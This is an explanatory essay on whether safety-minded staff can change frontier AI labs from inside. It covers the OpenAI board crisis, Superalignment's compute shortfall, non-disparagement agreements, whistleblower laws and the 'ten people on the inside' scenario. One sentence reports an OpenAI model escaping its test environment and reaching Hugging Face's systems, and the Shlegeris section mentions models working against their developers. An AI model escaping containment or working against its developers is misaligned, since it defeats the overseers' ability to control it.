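# Can safety-minded employees change frontier AI labs from inside?

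## The case for working inside, 2021 to 2023

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three have expressed concern that AI could cause a catastrophe, and all three employ people who take that danger very seriously. Not all of these safety-minded staff work on safety teams, and many took the job partly because they hoped to change what the company does. The insider influence thesis is the claim that such staff can make a lab's decisions or culture safer than they would otherwise be.

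Someone weighing a job offer from a lab has a practical reason to care whether employees can change it from inside. The job pays well and teaches a great deal, but most jobs at a lab also help it build more powerful systems sooner. Influence over the company might outweigh that harm, but without it the work itself has to justify the job. One guide to the decision is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want their careers to do good.

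An employee might have influence through any of four channels:

- doing safety work that the lab then uses, such as a test for dangerous abilities or better protection of a model against theft;
- arguing in internal decisions, for instance over whether a model is ready for release;
- shifting colleagues' attitudes, so that people who had never thought much about catastrophe begin to allow for it;
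- leaving, or threatening to leave.

An employee can achieve one of these without another. A security engineer may make theft harder at a company whose executives ignore her views on everything else, and a researcher may persuade his whole team and still lose every decision that matters. The words "than they would otherwise be" also make the thesis hard to test, because nobody can observe what the lab would have been like without these people. The evidence is indirect and consists of what staff asked for, what the company then did, and whether it had other reasons to do it.

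### Exit and voice

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is about how firms, organisations and states find out that they are getting worse. Exit means leaving, quietly or with a public explanation. Voice means staying and trying to change the organisation by objecting or persuading.

Hirschman's main interest was in how exit and voice interact. A credible threat of exit can strengthen voice, since managers have reason to listen to people they need to keep. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained loudest, tend to leave first. He had noticed this in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had moved their freight to the roads.

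Both effects plausibly operate at frontier labs. Skilled researchers are scarce and rival labs want them, so labs have reason to take a threat to leave seriously. For the same reason, an unhappy researcher can go elsewhere instead of pushing for change, which leaves the lab with those who minded less. Hirschman also described a trap for people who stay in an organisation that harms the public. Leaving does not protect them from the harm, so the worse the organisation gets, the more strongly they feel they must stay to prevent something worse. That feeling may be correct, but anyone can have it at any stage, so it is a poor guide to when to leave.

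### The founding of Anthropic

The first large test of working inside came in 2021, when seven OpenAI staff, by 80,000 Hours' count, left to start Anthropic in a split related to differing views on safety. They included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research; his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy; Jack Clark, who had directed policy; Chris Olah, who had led the work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model); and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3.

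One can read this as a failure of voice. These people had more say inside OpenAI than almost any new employee could expect, and they still concluded they would do better elsewhere. If a vice president of research cannot steer a company the way he wants, a new hire seems unlikely to succeed.

Anthropic's founding also looks like a success for leaving. The founders could write their own lab's rules, and OpenAI had to take a new competitor seriously. It is unclear whether this made the world safer, since it also added another company to the race. OpenAI mostly lost senior people with the standing to argue, but it still had safety researchers. None of the seven members of its main alignment team, which worked on making models do what people intend, moved to Anthropic, and OpenAI later hired Jan Leike to lead that work.

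Either way, the precedent is of limited use to someone with an ordinary job offer, because an engineer who resigns does not usually start a rival company.

### The responsible scaling policy and its spread

The strongest early evidence that leaving a lab worked is the first responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. The policy is a set of rules that tie a lab's further development or release of models to safety measures.

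The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. Anthropic put its own models of the time at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet useful enough to pose a real threat. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed low-level autonomous abilities. Each level had security and release requirements. Anthropic (2023) promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training resources adjusted for better methods) and every three months. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that testing would give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

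Several provisions directly affected employees' voice. The board had to approve any change, after consultation with a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A named officer would report to both every quarter. By the time it reached level 3, Anthropic would also have a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously. An employee who objected to a training run could now point to a rule instead of setting her own judgement against an executive's. But the rule would last only as long as the company wanted to keep it, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

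In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) hoped that other labs would take up the idea and start a "race to the top". According to 80,000 Hours, the policy "seems to have influenced" OpenAI and Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours discloses a tie to Anthropic through its largest funder, one of whose co-founders is married to Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* later made the claim more firmly, stating that the company's policy did encourage others and that both rivals adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months".

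The dates fit OpenAI better than Google DeepMind. Five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that it was developing a Preparedness Framework, and it published a first version on 18 December. Google DeepMind took eight months, presenting its version in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) on 17 May 2024. OpenAI also explained that it was not calling its document a responsible scaling policy because abilities can jump without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. This is a small piece of evidence too, since it shows that OpenAI had the name in mind.

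But ARC Evals, an outside group that tests models for dangerous abilities, also used the name "responsible scaling policy", and Anthropic credited it with originating the framework that inspired Anthropic's. When OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) acknowledged other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies, it linked to ARC Evals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* points out that OpenAI's document is similar in structure to the outline ARC Evals published a week after Anthropic's policy. ARC Evals had also tested both companies' models before release. The two companies' frameworks may therefore resemble each other because both drew on ARC Evals' work.

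Governments were pushing in the same direction. In its October statement for the AI safety summit in Britain, OpenAI presented the framework as one way of meeting voluntary commitments it had made in July, before Anthropic's policy existed. By then OpenAI also had a joint board with Microsoft, which had reviewed the release of GPT-4. Anthropic welcomed the British government's advocacy of the approach in its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. Google DeepMind published its framework a week before a summit in Seoul, where it was due to discuss it, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. Sixteen companies made safety commitments at that summit. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, formerly ARC Evals. A footnote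 in a later edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI together.

Anthropic's example probably led OpenAI to produce its framework sooner and made such documents look normal, while much of the content and some of the pressure came from outside the labs. Being first had some influence. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, puts the number of later adopters at eleven. But the episode gives only partial support to the insider influence thesis, because it shows a rival company and a nonprofit influencing OpenAI and offers little evidence about employees who argued for change there. Anthropic's policy credits the framework to the nonprofit, ARC Evals, and to Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment team before he left. Safety-minded staff at the other labs presumably helped write the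 frameworks, which would count as the first channel, safety work that the lab then uses. It is much harder to say whether they also persuaded their executives to want a framework.

### The 80,000 Hours career review

Benjamin Hilton wrote the original review for 80,000 Hours in June 2023, and Arden Koehler led a substantial revision in August 2024. The overall verdict in both is "it's complicated".

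The case in favour rests on particular jobs. 80,000 Hours singles out technical safety research, some governance work, the design of policies like Anthropic's, and information security. People in these roles get access to stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would find outside. They can also reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. This argument barely depends on the insider influence thesis, because it requires only that the lab use their work.

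The counterargument is that working at a lab speeds up AI. The overwhelming majority of roles, including sales and fundraising, help the company towards its goal and so leave everyone less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours calls this argument very powerful but adds several qualifications. Training ever larger models probably speeds up AI the most, while adapting finished models to particular uses does so much less. Safety work can also speed up AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, made models both easier to control and more useful. Delay could also do harm if computing power accumulates in the meantime and makes later progress more abrupt. The resulting rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up AI, with some exceptions.

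Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the exceptions are too generous. In a podcast passage that a reader posted under *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024), he found it acceptable to take a job doing genuine safety work at a lab. But he called it "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his view of the danger to build more capable models in order to gain experience or be a good influence on the company.

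80,000 Hours finds replaceability a weak, though common, answer to such criticism. The argument is that if many people want the job, someone else would do the same work if you turned it down, so your refusal changes nothing. But a job offer suggests that you would do the work better than the runner-up, which is worse if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, so one more willing candidate means more work gets done. There is also a common-sense moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it.

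The runner-up for a safety job probably cares about safety too, so taking that job may add little to the number of safety-minded employees at a lab. A safety-minded engineer on an ordinary product or training team more likely displaces someone who would never have objected to anything. The argument for gaining influence from inside is therefore strongest for the very jobs that do most to speed up AI.

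Another concern is value drift, a change in an employee's views caused by colleagues, pay or status rather than by good reasons. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against working at labs because of it. The review describes a complete reversal as unlikely, since the leading labs take the risks at least somewhat seriously. But someone who joins because the company is too relaxed about the risks may well become more relaxed herself, because she and her colleagues influence each other and they outnumber her.

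Pay adds to the problem because it is high and often rewards staying, and some people stay longer than they think they should. This weakens the threat of leaving, which gives employees' objections some of their force. Employees are therefore advised to stay ready to quit by keeping savings, friends and intellectual company outside the lab, and to keep asking themselves whether they could still leave. In the 2023 text, 80,000 Hours suggested that people in any career save six to twelve months of living costs. Being ready to quit is usually framed as protection for the employee, but it should also make her objections more credible.

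Objecting can also hurt the person who objects. In a comment on Koehler's post, one reader described representing about a hundred colleagues in a pay dispute at a software company. He then faced intimidating meetings with human resources, and he kept quiet from then on. He could not prove retaliation. This is one anecdote from another industry, but a candidate who imagines speaking up can easily overlook the risk it describes.

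In its revised review, 80,000 Hours says that wanting to change a lab's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason you take a role there", though it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways. It adds that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignation probably make no difference in many cases and could backfire. Arguing badly for caution can leave colleagues less convinced, and criticism carries more weight from someone who is very good at the job. These are informed judgements based on surveys of people the organisation regards as experts, and nobody has measured how often staff objections succeed.

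The 2023 version did not contain that sentence. It listed the "possibility of shaping the lab's approach to governance, security, and standards" among the advantages of the job, which the revision dropped. The change is smaller than it looks, because 80,000 Hours had already told readers that they probably would not influence many specific decisions unless they were very senior. When asked in the comments about the common plan of joining as an engineer and pushing a little towards safe decisions, Hilton called it reasonable for many people, mainly as a way to build skills, but he was "more sceptical" about the pushing. The revision turned that doubt into advice. Koehler explained that events in the intervening year, including the first of the 2024 departures from OpenAI, had made the organisation more concerned about work at frontier labs.

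The review has changed little since then. By September 2026 it had gained a note on OpenAI's restructuring and some new links, but the sentence about influence was unchanged. Elsewhere, the organisation has become more positive about employees' influence. In a newer page, *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells lab employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon" and gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current staff objected to the company's political activities and obtained some commitments. The other two are people who had left the company. Jade Leung went on to become chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group.

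## What happened at OpenAI, November 2023 to 2025

### The board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Fortune, 2023). The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and most of its members had no financial stake in the business, so in principle they could put safety ahead of profit.

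By the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and took Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing" the company. Altman returned within days. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, three of the four directors who had voted him out, lost their seats. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had changed sides and signed the letter.

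OpenAI's staff showed that employees can reverse a major decision at a frontier lab, but in doing so they removed the directors most concerned about safety. They had advantages that a group of worried researchers would lack. Nearly everyone agreed, they had one simple demand, and they could move to Microsoft. They also had money at stake. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that Altman's return protected company shares worth millions of dollars to the staff. Employees who cared about safety could also have had a reason to sign, because if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the work would have continued without any nonprofit above it.

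People also disagree about how much, if at all, the crisis was about safety. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) that the directors doubted Altman would share safety-relevant information candidly. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that worries about product safety had not caused it. Either way, the new board was more business-minded, and safety-minded staff had lost their most powerful allies.

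### Superalignment and the missing computing power

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all of humanity. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power covered only what it had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. In the last case, OpenAI could have delivered very little for three years and still said that it was on schedule.

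According to half a dozen such people, the team's total never came close to 20%. The team drew on the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Leadership routinely turned those requests down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but its more ambitious ideas stalled. Kahn's sources were anonymous and gave no exact figure for what the team received. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

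Five of the sources said that the shortage of computing power grew worse after the board crisis, while another said that the team had been short from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the sources described him as the only member of the team with enough political capital to win arguments over computing power. The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to influence a lab by arguing inside it, because the team could not get enough computing power even with a public promise from the company and a co-founder at its head. Its access then depended on Sutskever's standing, which he lost in a separate dispute.

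### Leike's resignation

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) safely. Leike posted "I resigned" the next day and explained why on 17 May.

He wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research. But he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to devote far more of its effort to preparing for the next generations of models, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". For months his team had been "sailing against the wind". It had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and the research was getting harder to do.

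Leike ended by urging the employees who remained to act with the gravity their work required. He said he believed they could bring about the cultural change it needed, and wrote, "I am counting on you" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). This was a lot to ask of people with less authority, since he had been unable to get that change himself as the head of a team.

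OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They also described a different approach, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future ones safe. So part of the dispute was about which research was worth doing. That could explain why Superalignment got a smaller budget, but not why OpenAI had promised the team so much ten months earlier.

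At the end of May OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors. VentureBeat described the committee as an attempt to meet the concerns on the company's own terms. The timing suggests that the resignations and the press coverage had some effect, though the committee did nothing to restore the team or its computing power.

The same week, Leike joined Anthropic to continue the research there. A few days earlier, Salib had reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place for a worried researcher to work, since it had the best models and enormous resources. People who sincerely feared AI would therefore leave only if the company had clearly stopped supporting safety work. But Leike gave up much less than Salib assumed, because a rival lab was ready to employ him. His departure is still good evidence that he had lost the argument at OpenAI, but weaker evidence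 that nobody could do useful safety work there.

### Kokotajlo and the non-disparagement agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He said he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. His doubts predated the board crisis, but he told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that the removal of the safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal".

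Employees who left OpenAI normally signed a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the clause existed. OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, and they lasted for life. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

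These terms weakened both exit and voice. A researcher could leave quietly and keep her money, or explain why she had left and risk losing it. If researchers left silently, colleagues and the public could not tell a protest from an ordinary job change.

The secrecy ended on 17 May 2024, when Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* noted that Vox published more five days later, based on documents from former employees. Altman and other senior executives had signed some of them. Gizmodo took the signatures to suggest that Altman did know about the provision, though he may have signed without reading it.

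On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It said it would drop the language from future exit papers, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised. People with mutual agreements might still be bound, and confidentiality duties still applied.

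This concession was quick and concrete. OpenAI had used the terms for about seven years, and the letter came six days after the first Vox article. Current employees had also complained, which put some pressure on the company from inside, but the decisive steps came from former employees and a journalist. Kokotajlo could speak because he had refused to sign, others passed on documents, and Vox's reporting made the practice embarrassing.

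The departures continued. In August 2024 Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI were left. "I think it’s just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman, though he could not speak to everyone's reasons. Some of those who stayed had found similar work on other teams, and others at OpenAI worked on the safety of its existing models. Still, the loss was large for so small a field, and it fits Hirschman's worry that the people most likely to object are the first to leave.

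Kokotajlo thought the employees who remained faced pressure to conform, because the majority's opinions and their own incentives shaped what seemed reasonable inside the company. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining more say over what was fit to publish. Still, he did not regret joining. He said he had learned useful things and probably made a positive difference, but should have left sooner.

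### The right to warn letter

People released from the ban on criticism still could not freely reveal what they knew. On 4 June 2024 Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and colleagues published an open letter about this problem, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies hold important information about the dangers of their systems and have little duty to share it, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower law helped little because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

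Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees signed anonymously, as did two of the former ones. The other two signatories were Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

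- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through a person's vested pay;
- a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

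The fourth was the most demanding, since a company would have to tolerate some leaks. The signatories accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then.

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, was sympathetic but found that the letter contained little about what safe development would look like. The only specific complaint he found in the accompanying newspaper coverage was some employees' belief that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first, but later acknowledged that it had tried an early version on a small number of users before its joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed it. Newton suggested that the letter lacked detail because the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. That is a fair defence,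 but outsiders still could not judge how serious the undisclosed problems were.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial. It had also created an anonymous hotline for staff, and in October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns. A company hotline falls short of the second request, which also called for a route to regulators and an independent body. Meanwhile, whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's earlier agreements, so by October officials were pressing the company too.

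Anthropic came closer to granting the first request. In July 2024, after criticism on an online forum, it acknowledged that some of its exit agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them. That October, it revised its responsible scaling policy to rule out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. The forum criticism was the immediate cause, but the scandal at OpenAI had made such terms much harder to defend. No lab adopted all four principles as the signatories had proposed them.

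### From the letter to whistleblower law

When the letter appeared, California was already considering legal protection for whistleblowers in SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models by state senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024. Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders wrote to Wiener that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but Wiener brought back its whistleblower provisions in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

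SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and from using contracts to silence them. Protected reports can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The act makes part of the letter's second request law, but it does not protect an employee who goes to the press.

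The law also covers few people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. In its final form, the law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may not qualify. The danger must also be very large, and Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, object to the threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Former employees made some of the public case for the law, but state politicians started the process and decided how far it went.

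Congress has moved more slowly. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or public health and safety, even if nobody has broken a law. This matters because the risks these employees worry about may not involve breaking one. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

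The influence of former staff on the bill can be traced fairly directly. Senator Chuck Grassley's office justified it by pointing to AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, a practice the OpenAI departures had exposed. Twenty-two groups backed the bill. It went to a Senate committee, and in June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That version would also cover contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

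By December 2026 Congress had turned its attention to three larger bills that would create a federal regulator for frontier AI, but none had become law. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). That might help a worried employee in a different way, since someone with official authority would already be on site. Meanwhile, politicians were still relying on requests. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

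### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Former staff also tried to preserve the nonprofit's control over OpenAI. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit would receive shares but give up control. That control was still the main legal check on the company's commercial interests, although the events of November 2023 gave reason to doubt how effective it was in practice.

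In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a rival lab. The former employees argued that OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit people and that giving it up would betray the mission. Later that month, former staff joined academics and nonprofit leaders in an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from giving up nonprofit control. Both officials oversee charities in their states, and OpenAI operates in California and is incorporated in Delaware.

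On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Few people other than the former employees could explain what the structure had meant inside the company. But a coalition of Californian nonprofits had been pressing the state since January, Musk was suing, and only the attorneys general could block the deal. The former employees probably strengthened the case, but it is hard to credit them with more.

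In June 2025, two watchdog groups published a collection of insider accounts and documents about Altman's leadership, which Fortune covered in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI completed a revised restructuring with the attorneys general's consent. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint its directors. The attorneys general also made it a condition that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. A nonprofit committee can halt the release of a model.

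The campaigners had therefore prevented the original plan but had not preserved the old structure. According to Fortune (2026), the nonprofit board no longer had sole control of the business. Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026, and Toner and McCauley testified about their decision to dismiss Altman. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so his case failed without settling whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

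## The argument over influence and complicity after the departures

The departures of 2024 made it hard to argue that safety-minded staff could steer OpenAI as a whole. Some people who still favoured working inside now argued only that a few worried employees could make a careless company less dangerous, even if its leaders were never persuaded. Critics answered that staying on those terms meant helping the company do harm.

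### Ten people in a careless company

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, described such a company in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). The company is in a great hurry, and its leaders sometimes talk about the risks of AI but do not take seriously the danger that a model might work against its developers. Ten employees do take it seriously, but they have little political capital and keep their jobs only as long as the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. The company is at least informal enough that people who want to do something can usually do it.

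The ten could gather evidence of danger, add safeguards to the company's own use of its models, or research ways to make later models trustworthy. They will get little computing power for this work, and their colleagues would have any measure removed as soon as it slowed them down. Shlegeris therefore favours methods whose complicated parts stay within the safety team.

Shlegeris thinks ten safety-minded employees at a lab are much better than none and could substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful about it. Without them, the lab may not take even precautions that require almost no effort. They can also use research by the far larger number of worried people outside. When a reader asked whether fewer safety staff should quit, he said he usually advises against leaving a company that has very few, depending on the person's skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where plenty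 of others would try to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Shlegeris imagined the group having 3% of the company's computing power. If the company has 1,000 researchers, the ten are 1% of them, so each would have three times the average share. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop the scenario, had argued for going above 1% because some of the group's requests would be plainly reasonable and useful to other teams. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, commented that the share would be smaller, because a safety team needs less computing power than a team building stronger models and a careless company would value the safety team's work less. He guessed 0.3%, which would give each of the ten less than a third of the average.

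Another commenter thought 3% of computing power would probably be more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team. Spread evenly, the promise came to 5% a year, which would be less than 3% of OpenAI's total once its computing power had grown by more than two-thirds. The team could not get even what it had been publicly promised, so Shah's figure looks more realistic. But he did not base his argument on that figure, because he thought people could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

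Shah's main objection was that almost every useful measure makes someone's work harder. Even finding out what is going on in a large company means bothering other people, and its systems are so complicated that small changes can break things. He accepted that the team could review the company's internal use of AI after the fact without much disruption, especially if the results were also useful to the business. The reply was that he was generalising too much from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated.

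Shah also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve much, and the scenario's defenders agreed that some of the ten would need political skills that are rare in the field. Even those skills might not be enough, because, as other readers pointed out, the company could stop hiring people it saw as troublemakers or move its most important work to a small trusted circle.

### How many safety staff the labs have

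Real labs differ greatly from the imagined one and from each other. Olson (2026) estimated in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her count as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

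On these numbers, xAI has fewer than the ten people in Shlegeris's scenario, and *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* lists both xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek as having almost no safety teams. OpenAI seems to have twenty times as many people as the scenario needs. But it is unclear what Olson counted as safety work, which can include protecting users' mental health or blocking misuse. When Kokotajlo gave Goldman an estimate of 16 in 2024, he counted only people working on long-term safety, and by that narrower standard even OpenAI was not far from ten. Olson's method also misses worried engineers on ordinary teams.

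The count would be harder to repeat. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI merged safety and research under a single vice president in July 2026, and its head of safety left.

### What inside information is worth

People at a lab also learn things that outsiders find out later or never. In *How useful is the information you get*, written with Anders, Shlegeris guessed that a lab's private information would be about as useful to him as knowing now what well-connected outsiders will know in 2.5 months. The lab employees he asked gave a similar median answer.

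His figure is low partly because he already hears a lot from friends at the labs, so a less connected person would gain more. An employee also sees only her own company's secrets, and not all of those. Shlegeris thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about how a company trains its models to behave, what goes wrong, and how it deals with the problems. Early news of new models matters less than it used to. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten months, but competition now pushes labs to release sooner.

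Shlegeris expects the gap to widen again if AI speeds up AI research so much that one company pulls clearly ahead and can hold its models back. That would strengthen the case for having someone inside, though an insider would help only if the company still told its ordinary researchers what was happening.

### Contributing to harm

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks it once made some sense to place safety-minded people at the labs, because the companies were small and an employee might have shaped their culture. She thinks this changed around the launch of ChatGPT, when the labs had a valuable product and were racing to win. In her view, a worried person who joins now cannot redirect a company with a thousand or more people and investors to satisfy, and probably becomes a "henchman for a supervillain megaproject". Remmelt Ellen, another critic, suspects that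 safety research at the labs is often close to ceremonial because it cannot keep up with the growth of the models. He would think better of it if more of the researchers were willing to blow the whistle.

Sincere concern about safety can even help the business. In an earlier column, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), Olson attributed part of Anthropic's "ruthless efficiency" to its mission-obsessed culture.

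The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered most of these criticisms when he moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the written guidelines for Claude's behaviour. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Carlsmith agrees with the critics about the danger. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

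He nevertheless thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A lab can do some useful things better than anyone else, such as publishing evidence of alarming behaviour in the most advanced models. He argues that if only Anthropic shut down, some rivals would race ahead anyway. He is wary of any hope that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing when doing so would badly hurt its business.

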